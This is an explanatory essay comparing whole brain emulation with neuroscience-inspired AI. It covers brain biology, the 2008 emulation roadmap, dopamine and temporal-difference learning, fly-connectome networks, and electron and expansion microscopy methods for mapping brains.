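# Whole brain emulation and neuroscience-inspired AI: which could come first, and what emulated minds could become

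## Two ways to build a mind from knowledge of the brain

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to scan a particular brain in fine detail and run a working model of it on a computer. A good enough model of a person's brain would be an emulated person, with that person's memories and habits of mind. Neuroscience-inspired AI borrows only general principles from brain science, such as how brains learn, and uses them to build new systems that don't copy any particular brain. Either project might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work. Emulation is still at an early stage. Researchers published the wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, and nobody has yet built a faithful emulation of that worm.

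### Neurons, synapses and plasticity

A neuron is a cell that receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own along a longer fibre called the axon. When its combined inputs push the voltage across its membrane past a threshold, it fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond. Neurons in the human cortex often fire only 0.5 to 4 times a second at baseline, and some reach 10 to 20 times a second or more during a task, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a technical survey of the field (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

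A synapse is the junction where the axon of one neuron meets another neuron. At most synapses, an arriving spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. The size of that effect is the strength of the synapse. Other chemicals, called neuromodulators, spread more widely and change how populations of neurons respond.

Brains learn largely through plasticity, the way synapses change with use. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) describes plasticity at several speeds: some changes in synaptic strength fade within seconds, others build up over minutes to hours, and neurons grow new synapses and prune old ones over days to weeks. Engineers usually train an artificial neural network, then use it with its connections fixed, whereas a brain keeps rewiring itself throughout life.

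The usual figures for a human brain are 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, but both are uncertain. The neuron count comes from four men's brains, and Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that so small a sample can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. A later count of five women's brains by the same method gave a range of 61 to 73 billion, which barely overlaps the first, and Goriely found no clear explanation for the gap. For synapses, Zanichelli and colleagues cite 164 trillion, give or take 17 per cent, in the neocortex alone, and anywhere from 100 to 1,000 trillion in the whole brain. The neurons are also spread unevenly, with about 69 billion of the 86 billion in the cerebellum, at the back of the head, and only 16 billion in the cerebral cortex.

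### Three routes to general intelligence

The brain is the only working example of general intelligence, and engineers can ignore it, borrow from it or copy it. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, described roughly these three options in an article for The Conversation.

Building AI without reference to the brain takes a learning method, data and computing power, but no biology. The result is a general system whose knowledge comes from its training data. Bostrom pictured a mathematical version of this route, in which programmers work from first principles and can prove theorems about how their system will behave. The field instead built large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT. These learn by predicting the next word across enormous amounts of text, and their makers cannot prove much about them. This approach is closer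 to a path Bostrom listed separately and liked less, in which sheer computing power substitutes for insight.

Building neuroscience-inspired AI requires knowing some of the principles by which the brain works. Some are already known. Bostrom's examples are that the brain is a neural network, learns by reinforcement (from reward and punishment) and processes perceptions in a hierarchy. A few more may remain to be found, and a programmer who knew the necessary principles could leave out most of the biological detail. One possible result is brain-like AGI, which would run learning algorithms close to the human brain's but hold no one's memories. It would be a general learner and would have to acquire its knowledge after it was built.

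Whole brain emulation requires a detailed map of one brain and knowledge of how its parts behave. In Bostrom's outline, technicians would preserve the brain, slice it thinly, photograph the slices through microscopes and use software to trace the connections between neurons. They would then combine that map with models of how each type of neuron behaves. If this worked well enough, the emulation would keep the beliefs, desires and personality of the person scanned. Bostrom thought a distorted, only roughly human mind would probably come earlier.

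In the 2026 memo's analogy, scanning a brain is like reading off the weights of an artificial neural network, the numbers that give the strength of each connection. Working out how neurons respond and learn, which the memo calls functionalization, is like finding the rules for using and changing those weights. An emulation needs both the weights and the rules, while brain-like AGI needs only a rough version of the rules, so long as the system learns well. An emulation needs more accurate rules because a person whose synapses changed in slightly the wrong way might gradually become someone else.

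### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where it describes software that reproduces the inner workings of another machine, as when a modern laptop runs the programs of an obsolete one. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, the report that gave the field its vocabulary, made the idea precise. Take a system with a state *x* that changes from one moment to the next by a rule *f*, given inputs *I*, while a second rule *g* turns the state into outputs *O*:

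x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model with its own state *X* and rules *F* and *G* simulates this system if, from a matching start and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs to within some tolerance. It emulates the system if *F* is also the same rule as *f* once each state of the model has been paired with exactly one state of the original, so an emulation has to match how the original's internal state changes as well as its outputs.

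No model of a brain could meet this definition exactly. In a chaotic system, tiny initial differences grow until two copies behave differently, and Sandberg and Bostrom point out that as few as three connected neurons can be chaotic. They therefore suggest a looser standard that requires only that the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own random noise. An emulated person could then make different choices from the original, as long as the original might have made them.

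Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model learns to imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent a plausible answer. A true emulation would find the stored memory, or report that there was none. The diary doesn't contain enough information to determine the writer's brain, because many different brains could have written it. By the estimate in the 2026 memo, a description of one person's synapses would fill about 2 petabytes. A million words of diary take up a few megabytes, several hundred million times less. Much of the information in the synapses may not affect anything the person would ever say, so the ratio may overstate the loss, but it is hard to see how the diary could supply what is missing.

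Simulation may still be a good route to AGI. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) classes today's language models as simulations and notes that they already surpass people at many cognitive tasks. Someone who wants a contract drafted has no reason to care whether a simulation or an emulation drafts it. The distinction matters when someone wants a particular person's judgement on a question that person left no record about.

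### What counts as an emulation

Matching internal causes is a matter of degree, so Zanichelli and colleagues set a floor. They call a model that reaches it a "minimal brain emulation". In the web edition of their survey, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the criteria are that the model must:

- cover approximately all the neurons of the brain;
- follow an accurate connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses that join them;
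- represent the diversity of cell types;
- use at least point neurons, which are model neurons with no shape that add up their inputs and fire at a threshold;
- run at the timescale on which real neurons spike.

A model that meets all five is only a candidate. Researchers still have to compare its predictions with measurements to determine how faithfully it matches the animal.

Long-term learning is missing from the list. The survey grades brain models on plasticity, from static networks to ones that grow and prune connections, and on how long they can learn for, from seconds to years, but the minimum standard requires neither. A minimal emulation could therefore have synapses frozen at the moment of the scan. According to the 2026 memo, such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could form no new memories. A frozen human emulation might still hold everything the original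 person remembered. Schons, who co-wrote the survey, uses a stricter standard in his guide for what he calls biologically faithful emulation. It includes full growth and pruning of connections, neurons modelled in several compartments, interacting neuromodulators and a virtual body. A claim that someone has "emulated" a brain may refer to either standard.

"Whole brain" needs a threshold too, because researchers use the phrase loosely. Zanichelli and colleagues set it at 90 per cent of the neurons in the biological brain. The cerebellum holds four-fifths of the neurons in a human brain, so a model could leave out half of the cerebral cortex, on which language and planning depend, and still meet this threshold. The web edition requires 95 per cent of neurons across 95 per cent of the brain's volume, which mostly fixes this problem, since the cerebellum takes up only about a tenth of the volume.

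### The 2008 roadmap

Most of these ideas go back to a workshop that the Future of Humanity Institute held in Oxford in May 2007 for specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. Sandberg and Bostrom turned its discussions into a roadmap the following year. Their central claim is that copying a brain requires knowledge of its parts but little understanding of the whole. Builders would need a database of the components and the rules by which they change from moment to moment. For example, if rhythmic firing across brain regions binds separate features into a single concept, a model with the correct neurons and wiring would produce those rhythms even if its builders didn't know what they were for. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge, however, that builders would need some theory to know which data to collect, and some understanding of higher-level function to test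 whether the model worked.

The claim rests on a premise that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. A computer's logic does not depend on the exact path of each electron, so an emulator can copy the bits and ignore the physics underneath. A turbulent fluid allows no such shortcut, because its small eddies feed into the large ones. They accept that whole brain emulation is feasible only if the brain, like the computer, has a level below which the details can be summarised. They think the synapse is a plausible cut-off, with a simple rule replacing its detailed chemistry, but they also cite a finding that complicates this view, that stimulating a single neuron can sway an animal's decision about what it senses. Zanichelli and colleagues still describe the question of which biological details matter as unresolved.

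To organise the possibilities, the roadmap adapts a scale of eleven levels of detail from John Fiala, one of the workshop's participants:

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Mental functions, described as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain regions and the links between them |
| 3 | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Individual spikes and the changing states of synapses |
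| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages within each cell |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes |
| 9 | Where those complexes lie within the cell |
| 10 | Random behaviour of single molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions |

Models further down the table require less insight and more computing power. A level 1 model requires a theory of what every brain area computes, while a level 11 model requires only physics but may need a computer that nobody could ever build. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants thought emulation would require detail at levels 4 to 6, two thought a coarser model would be enough, and two suspected that the first emulations would need level 8 or 9. Although these were guesses by a small group who had come to discuss emulation, they determined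 the range of levels on which the roadmap concentrates.

The roadmap also distinguishes two kinds of success. A species-generic emulation of a human brain would behave and learn as humans do without being any particular person. An individual emulation would resemble its original more than any other brain and would keep most of that person's memories and skills. The generic kind would be AGI, so emulation research could produce AGI before it could preserve a single person.

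The following discussion concerns what emulations would do. Whether they would be conscious is disputed. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation, says this depends on whether consciousness arises from the brain's computational structure. Sandberg and Bostrom set the question aside.

In practice, the plan requires scanning a brain, translating the images into a software model, and simulating that model on a computer with enough memory and processing power. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped that translation would include working out from the scan how each neuron and synapse functions, though they listed this among their main uncertainties. Zanichelli and colleagues treat recording living brains as a separate core capability, because a map of connections alone does not show how strongly the neurons drive one another.

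## What neuroscience-inspired AI takes from the brain

Neuroscience-inspired AI usually starts from one regularity in how brains work, which a researcher writes as an equation or a network design. If the method improves a computer's performance at some task, engineers keep it, whether or not it still resembles a brain. Two well-known examples are a rule for learning from reward and a design for recognising images. Both are only partly cases of AI copying discoveries in neuroscience, though people often describe them that way.

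### Learning from prediction errors

Temporal-difference learning is a method for predicting future reward. The system keeps an estimate V(s) of how much reward will follow from each situation s. When it moves to the next situation, it computes a prediction error:

δ(t) = r(t+1) + γV(s(t+1)) − V(s(t))

Here r is the reward just received, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. A positive error means things went better than expected. The system adds a fraction α of the error to V(s(t)), which improves its next prediction.

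Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable moments and juice worth 1 always follows it. Let γ be 1 and α be 0.5, and let the reward expected before the light stay at 0.

| Trial | Error when the light appears | Error when the juice is due | Value of the light afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Next trial, juice withheld | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

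Over repeated trials, the prediction error moves from the juice to the light that predicts it, and it turns negative if the juice fails to come. The neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz had recorded the same pattern in monkey neurons that release dopamine, a neuromodulator. At first the cells fired when the juice arrived. After training, they fired at the signal that predicted the juice and stopped firing when expected juice didn't appear. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Schultz, Dayan and Montague matched these recordings to the formula.

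The computer scientist Richard Sutton had published the formula almost a decade earlier, in 1988, building on psychologists' models of how animals learn associations. So the idea passed from the study of animal behaviour into computer science, and then into neuroscience. Similarly, in 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues at DeepMind found signs of a newer AI method in the dopamine neurons of mice. This method learns the whole range of possible rewards instead of their average. The brain recordings mostly reassured engineers that a method they already had was worth pursuing.

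### From the visual cortex to convolutional networks

Biology's influence on image recognition is easier to trace. From 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Some, which they called simple cells, responded to an edge at one angle in one place. Others, which they called complex cells, responded to an edge at one angle anywhere in a small region. They suggested that each complex cell pools signals from several simple cells. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima built the neocognitron, an artificial network that alternated layers modeled on simple and complex cells. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network to read handwritten postcodes.

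Networks of this kind are convolutional, meaning that they slide one small filter across the whole image. A filter that looks at 5 by 5 pixels has 25 weights, while a separate filter for every position in a 28 by 28 image would take 19,600. Brains can't share weights this way, because a neuron has no way to copy the synapses of a neuron elsewhere. The layout of these networks came from biology, but much of what made them trainable came from mathematics and engineering, including LeCun's training method, backpropagation. It works backwards from an error in the output to adjust every weight, and neuroscientists still dispute whether brains do anything equivalent.

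Later work suggests that the layout of convolutional networks partly substitutes for data. *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2020) tested a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, which has very little visual structure built in. Convolutional networks did better when both learned from about a million images, but the transformer matched or beat them with 300 million.

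### What today's leading models owe to neuroscience

Demis Hassabis and three colleagues made the best-known case for the field in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017). They thought neuroscience could suggest new algorithms and validate existing ones, as with dopamine. One example was experience replay, in which a system stores past events and trains on them again, much as the hippocampus replays recent experience during sleep. DeepMind used it in the program that learned to play Atari games. But Long-Ji Lin had introduced the method in AI in 1992, two years before the best-known recordings of replay in sleeping rats.

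In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023), Anthony Zador and 26 co-authors set out a programme for the future, including an "embodied Turing test" in which an artificial animal would have to move and behave as capably as the living one. They also described neuroscience as a long-standing driver of progress in AI. That historical claim deserves more scrutiny than the proposal, because many of them had built careers across the two fields.

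There is a good case that neuroscience shaped AI. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the artificial neuron in 1943 as a simplified biological one, and every leading model today is a network of units derived from it. The brain's example also gave a small group of researchers a reason to keep working on such networks during decades when most of the field preferred explicit rules and logic.

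Recent contributions of that size are much harder to find. The transformer came out of work on machine translation in 2017, and its "attention" has little in common with the biological kind beyond the name. Next-word prediction, the optimisers that adjust the weights and the systems that spread training over thousands of chips were not based on specific findings from brain recordings. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in language models over roughly the previous decade to more computing power, which leaves at most 40 per cent for better methods of any origin. Samuel Gershman, a neuroscientist at Harvard, reviewed the standard examples in 2024 and concluded that ideas had mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience.

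Reinforcement learning is still used to train language models, but its link to dopamine has weakened. The method OpenAI used to train early versions of ChatGPT includes a network that estimates future reward, and it computes errors like the one above. DeepSeek's later alternative drops that network and compares several answers to the same question.

On balance, neuroscience supplied much of AI's foundation before about 1990 and very little of what has improved the leading models since. Progress without neuroscience could still stall, and people who expect this usually point to something that brains have and language models lack.

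### Byrnes's account of brain-like AGI

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute in California, has given one of the more detailed accounts of what AI might take from the brain. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) he divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, makes up about 96 per cent of the human brain by volume. It "learns from scratch", by which he means that its outputs are at first no more useful to the animal than random signals and become useful only through experience. The much smaller steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that the genome specifies in some detail. These circuits produce hunger, pain, the startle reflex and, he thinks, the basis of human social feeling.

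Roughly, the learning subsystem estimates V in the prediction-error formula, and the steering subsystem supplies r. A builder of brain-like AGI would therefore need both a learning algorithm and a set of drives, and could choose drives quite unlike a person's. This worries Byrnes because most neuroscientists who think in terms of algorithms study the cortex and the brain regions that work with it. If they succeed first, engineers will have a powerful learning algorithm but no good idea of how to give it anything like compassion.

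Some striking evidence supports learning from scratch. Mriganka Sur's group at MIT rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets into what would normally have become auditory cortex, and neurons there came to respond to edges at particular angles, like the cells Hubel and Wiesel had found in cats. But Hubel and Wiesel also found cells tuned to edges in kittens that had never seen anything. That looks like innate knowledge, although waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before the eyes open and might provide some of the training. Byrnes can more easily explain a foal that stands within hours of birth, since he can attribute the ability to the brainstem and spinal cord.

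### The genome argument

Byrnes also argues that the learning algorithm can't be very complicated. The human genome has only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and they have to build the liver and the immune system as well as the brain. If the algorithm is reasonably simple, people might discover it without first cataloguing the brain's biology.

The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters at two bits each, or some 775 megabytes. Describing one person's synapses takes 2 petabytes, more than two million times as much, so genes can't list the connections of an adult brain and can only encode rules for growing and changing them.

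The genome's limit on the rules themselves is much looser. Rands and colleagues estimated in 2014 that natural selection preserves 8.2 per cent of the human genome, which comes to about 64 megabytes, or well over a million lines of computer code. nanoGPT, a teaching program for training small language models, has about 600 lines, not counting the software libraries it uses. An algorithm could easily fit within the genome and still be far more complicated than anything in machine learning.

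Counting genes doesn't narrow this down. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons but about 20,000 protein-coding genes, roughly as many as humans, so gene count is a poor guide to what a nervous system can do. The comparison partly supports Byrnes, because it suggests that most genes do jobs common to all animals and few are specific to human intelligence. But genes are instructions to a living cell, where proteins fold and react according to chemistry that the genome doesn't have to specify. A programmer might have to write some of that behaviour explicitly. Byrnes would answer that engineers need only the function that the chemistry performs, which is plausible but has to be shown for each mechanism.

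In *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), Zador called this limit the genomic bottleneck and drew a different lesson from it. He argued that evolution has encoded a great deal of innate ability in the genome as compact wiring rules. On that view, much of what engineers should copy is the wiring an animal starts with, and a general learning algorithm would capture less of the brain's advantage than Byrnes expects.

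The genome argument is therefore good evidence that building a general learner doesn't require a map of an adult brain. It is weak evidence that the learner will be easy to find, because even a short program can take a very long time to discover. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the one encoded in the genome.

### Groups working from brain principles

Adam Marblestone, who runs the non-profit Convergent Research, thinks the missing ingredient is something close to Byrnes's steering subsystem. In the 2016 paper *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, he, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording argued that the brain trains itself on many different objectives, which vary between regions and change as a child develops. During its main phase of training, a language model has one objective, predicting the next word. If Marblestone is right, researchers should study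 how the brain generates its training signals at least as closely as how it learns from them. Astera, Byrnes's employer, has also funded its own research on AGI based on brain principles, through a laboratory called Obelisk.

The Thousand Brains Project bases its work on cortical columns, small vertical groups of neurons that look much alike across the cortex. Its founder, Jeff Hawkins, thinks that each column learns complete models of objects by tracking where on the object its input comes from, and that the columns then vote on what is present. The project's open-source system, Monty, learns to recognise household objects by moving a sensor over their surfaces. This tests the theory, but only on a narrow task that is far from general intelligence.

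Flourish has much more money but fewer results so far. Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, and Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who earlier created Internet Explorer, founded the company in 2025. It has raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, about a fifth of it from Jeff Bezos, according to Deutscher (2026), in *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*. Flourish plans an in-house laboratory with electron microscopes that will focus partly on cortical columns, and it reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. It intends to use what it learns to design algorithms and models, and has no plans to make chips. When it was raising the money, it had no product or working model to demonstrate, according to The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think*.

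Flourish's main argument is about energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and the company says a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times that, which fits the 700 watts an Nvidia H100 can draw. The Next Web describes a gap of thousands of times, using the training of a frontier model as its example. Neither figure compares energy per task. One card can answer many people at once, and millions of people may use a model after a single training run. A large saving might still be possible, but these ratios don't show how large.

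The US National Institutes of Health has also invited research proposals on combining neuroscience and AI, in its *BRAIN Initiative* notice (2026). An earlier government project suggests that the benefits to AI may take time. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started MICrONS in 2016 to improve machine learning by mapping a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. The map is a major achievement in neuroscience, but NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* still describes the benefit to AI as something the work "will likely" bring.

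### Networks wired like a fly's brain

Other researchers borrow from the brain more literally, using a connectome as the fixed layout of an artificial network and training everything else. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes FlyGM, a network built this way from the connectome of an adult fruit fly. FlyGM controls flybody, an existing physics simulation of the insect's body.

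At each step of walking, FlyGM receives 1,253 numbers describing the body's posture, its contacts with the ground, the path it should follow and what its eyes see. A trained encoder compresses these and passes them to the fly's sensory neurons. Every neuron then adds up the states of the neurons that connect to it, weighted by the number of synapses, with a minus sign for inhibitory inputs. A small trained function, the same for all neurons, computes each neuron's new state from this sum and a few learned numbers specific to that neuron. A trained decoder converts the states of the output neurons into 59 commands to the body. Jin and colleagues first trained the network to imitate a conventional controller that could already walk and fly, then improved it by reinforcement learning.

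To test whether the fly's wiring helped, they trained three other networks in the same way. One had shuffled connections but kept each neuron's number of inputs and outputs. Another had completely random connections, and the third was a conventional layered network with more parameters than FlyGM. The table gives the average error in the body's orientation, in degrees.

| Network | Walking straight at 2 cm/s | Turning sharply at 3 cm/s |
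|---|---|---|
| Fly connectome | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| Shuffled connectome | 7.8 | 13.6 |
| Random connections | 12.1 | 125.4 |
| Conventional network | 6.8 | 13.9 |

FlyGM also learned faster, and it kept its advantage when Jin and colleagues treated all connections as equal, regardless of synapse count. But it needed more memory and more computation per step than the conventional network.

If a connectome-based network can make a simulated fly walk, that is little evidence on its own that the connectome supplies the ability to walk. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) used deep reinforcement learning to connect a network based on a worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body, and the fly walked. Worms have no legs, so the skill must have come from the training. Brunton urged caution about interpreting such work in an article in The Transmitter, *'Digital sphinx' raises questions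 about connectome models*. The article appeared soon after the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly.

FlyGM has similar gaps between wiring and biology. Its connectome covers the brain but lacks the nerve cord, which coordinates the legs in a real fly, so the trained decoder has to coordinate them instead. Jin and colleagues also treat glutamate and histamine as excitatory, although both often inhibit neurons in flies. The network walks well, but with many of its signals reversed, it can't be working quite as the fly does. The remaining evidence that the wiring matters is the comparison with shuffled wiring, which depends on a fair control.

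*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) shows how easily such a comparison can go wrong. The study trained a model of the fly's visual system, with 45,669 neurons, to detect which way an edge is moving. At first the fly's wiring looked much better than random wiring, with an error of 0.514 against 0.698 after five training steps. But both networks had started from settings already tuned to the fly's wiring. When both started from the same untrained settings, the difference fell to 0.002, in favour of the random network.

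This is a useful warning about method, but it doesn't show whether wiring matters. Dhiman trained the networks for only five or ten steps. If the error is an average over the two coordinates of the direction, as is usual, a network that always output zero would have an error of 0.5, so these networks had probably learned almost nothing. Dhiman's stricter control shuffled connections while keeping each neuron's number of inputs and outputs, but it made only 250,000 swaps among 1.5 million connections, which would leave roughly 70 per cent of the fly's original wiring in place.

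In newer experiments with longer training, the fly's wiring did better than shuffled wiring, even on addition, which flies did not evolve to do. Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, used the connectome of a male fly and trained one number per connection. Their network got 92.8 per cent of unseen addition problems right, against 67.9 per cent for shuffled versions. On a task of matching scenes to descriptions, with a vocabulary of 100 words, it scored 61.6 per cent against 44.2. Small conventional networks can also learn to add within fixed limits, so the addition score itself matters less than the gap between the fly's wiring and the shuffled wiring.

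*Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) points to a possible reason. It compared the fly's wiring with randomised networks on visual tasks, and the fly's wiring did best among networks with short connections. Randomised networks could compete only by using longer connections, which take more of an animal's resources to grow and maintain. Long connections are much less of a burden for a computer, so part of what evolution optimised may be of no use to engineers.

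Some groups scale up patterns found in the connectome. *Biological Processing Units* (2025) starts with the roughly 3,000 neurons of a fly larva and generates networks up to five times that size with the same statistical pattern of connections. *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (2026) keeps selected features of the fly's visual system, such as separate channels for light and dark, and scales them up to process ordinary photographs and medical scans.

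## Scanning a particular brain

The fly connectomes behind these networks all came from dead flies, because mapping a brain down to its synapses requires cutting it up or swelling it. Researchers have mapped whole fly brains this way, but so far only tiny pieces of mouse and human cortex.

### Why the scan destroys the brain

A synapse is 200 to 800 nanometres wide, the gap between its two cells is 20 to 30 nanometres, and the thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that a scan needs voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres on a side to follow structures this small.

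No existing method can scan a whole living human brain in nearly enough detail for emulation. Most MRI scanners can't manage voxels as small as a tenth of a millimetre wide, and even a voxel that size would contain about 16 neurons and more than 100,000 synapses in human cortex. Light microscopes can distinguish single cells in a living animal, but only to a depth of 1 to 1.5 millimetres because brain tissue scatters light, and a human brain is about 150 millimetres across.

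Depth stops being a problem once technicians can cut the tissue. Electron microscopes resolve details smaller than 10 nanometres, but they image only a very thin layer at a time. Ordinary light microscopes can't separate points closer together than about 250 nanometres, so technicians must enlarge the tissue first to resolve synapses properly. X-rays can image several millimetres of tissue without cutting it, at a resolution approaching 30 nanometres. But the radiation can damage even preserved tissue, and the work usually requires a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator with long waiting lists.

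### From tissue to wiring diagram

The first step is fixation. As the animal dies, technicians pump chemicals through it that preserve the tissue's structure, and then they remove the brain. For electron microscopy, they also stain the brain with a heavy metal such as osmium, which makes cell membranes visible.

Next, researchers cut the brain. They have to cut a large one into slabs about a millimetre thick before they can slice it finely, and smooth slabs are harder to cut from bigger brains. A machine with a diamond knife cut 5,019 sections, each 30 nanometres thick, from a sample of human cortex and mounted them on tape, according to Popular Science's *See the most detailed map of human brain matter ever created*. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) used a different method to map a male fly's brain and nerve cord in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system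 connectome*. They cut the tissue into 66 pieces. Microscopes scanned the surface of each piece, and an ion beam shaved off a thin layer to expose a new surface. This cycle of scanning and shaving continued for about a year.

Software then aligns the images. Poor alignment is a leading cause of later mistakes, because a thin axon that appears to shift sideways between two images is easy to lose. For the male fly, engineers at Google also used a generative model to fill in the small gaps between pieces.

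After alignment, software works out which voxels belong to which neuron, a step called segmentation. One widely used program, the flood-filling network, starts inside a neuron and spreads outwards until it reaches the cell's membrane. Other networks find the synapses.

People then proofread the result, joining pieces of a neuron that the software left separate (split errors) and separating neurons that it joined (merge errors). Even rare errors matter because neurons are so long. An axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 sections if each is 20 nanometres thick. If the software made an error only once in every 100,000 sections on average, it would still make at least one on about two in five axons of that length. Some human axons are much longer, running from the cortex to the lower spine. In International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*, Gerald Rubin,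 a senior author of the fly study, described asking the engineers for a "less greedy" version of the software, because false joins take longer to fix than missing ones.

Finally, researchers sort the neurons into types by comparing their shapes and connections. The male fly has 11,691 types by this method.

### Electron microscopy and expansion microscopy

Nearly all existing connectomes come from electron microscopes. The main alternative, expansion microscopy, dates from 2015. Technicians soak the tissue in chemicals that form a gel throughout it, then add water. The gel swells and pulls the tissue's molecules apart while keeping their arrangement. If the tissue swells 16-fold in each direction, two points 20 nanometres apart end up 320 nanometres apart, which a light microscope can resolve.

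Tavakoli and colleagues (2025), in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, showed that individual neurons can be traced in expanded tissue with a light microscope. Their method, LICONN, expands the tissue in repeated steps, about 16-fold in total, and stains nearly all its protein so that every cell is visible. They imaged about a million cubic microns of mouse cortex, a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, and could trace the finest axons and the spines on dendrites. Zanichelli and colleagues rate the accuracy as comparable to that of the best electron microscopy.

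| | Multi-beam electron microscopy | LICONN |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Under 10 nm across; depth depends on the thickness of each layer, often 30 nm or more | About 20 nm across, 50 nm in depth |
| Sustained speed | 100 to 200 million voxels a second | About 17 million voxels a second |
| Price of one microscope | $0.5 million to $10 million | A few hundred thousand dollars |
| Molecular information | Very little | Antibodies mark chosen proteins in the same images |

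The last row may matter most for emulation. An electron micrograph shows where a synapse is and how big it is, but not which receptors it contains, so researchers have to predict even its neurotransmitter from its appearance. With LICONN, Tavakoli and colleagues labelled proteins that distinguish excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones. In the brain's supporting cells, they also labelled gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. Each extra round of staining and imaging takes time, but they found that a neural network could predict the positions of some proteins from the structural image alone.

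LICONN reached its speed with an ordinary microscope, and faster optics could increase it. A bigger concern is that the block of cortex was only 22 microns thick. Nobody has shown that expanded pieces of a whole brain will fit back together without distortions large enough to break the axons that cross between them.

### Taking people out of proofreading

Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that a proofreader needs around 40 hours to follow the local branches of one large neuron in mouse cortex, which would cost $400 at $10 an hour. Proofreading the male fly's neurons took 44 person-years, or about half an hour per neuron. Fly neurons are smaller and simpler, and the mouse estimate is for a particularly difficult type of cell.

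*Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER* (Januszewski, Templier and colleagues, 2025) describes Google software that segments the images, proposes many ways of assembling the fragments and uses a separate network to judge whether each assembled shape looks like a real neuron. The team tested it on all the axons in a block of mouse cortex, where it made about a tenth as many errors as the previous best method. They calculated that people could proofread a whole mouse brain up to 84 times faster than earlier estimates assumed. The images were of unusually high quality, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

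E11 Bio, a non-profit in California, wants to make the tissue itself easier to trace. In its method, PRISM, viruses carry genes for a set of marker proteins into a living animal's neurons, and each neuron makes a random combination of the proteins. After the animal dies, technicians stain for the proteins in successive rounds, and each cell's combination acts as a barcode. If an axon breaks off at a torn section and a fragment on the other side has the same barcode, the two are probably parts of the same neuron.

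In *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context*, Park, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) tested PRISM on about 10 million cubic microns of mouse hippocampus. Combining barcodes with shape made automatic tracing eight times more accurate and reconnected some branches across gaps of hundreds of microns. The improvement applies only to neurons that took up the barcode genes.

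Barcodes can be useful even when neurons share them. Twenty-five markers, each either present or absent, give 2²⁵ combinations, or about 34 million. In a human brain, each barcode would belong to more than 2,000 neurons, but most of those would be far apart. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that about 10 million neurons, roughly one in 8,000, would share a barcode with a neuron they connect to. Researchers could tell many of these neurons apart by position.

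Delivering the barcode genes to neurons is the harder problem. One of the better viruses for injection into the blood reaches only 5 to 20 per cent of the brain's cells. Neurons have to make the proteins themselves, so a person would need brain-wide gene therapy before death, and barcoding can't help with a brain that is already preserved.

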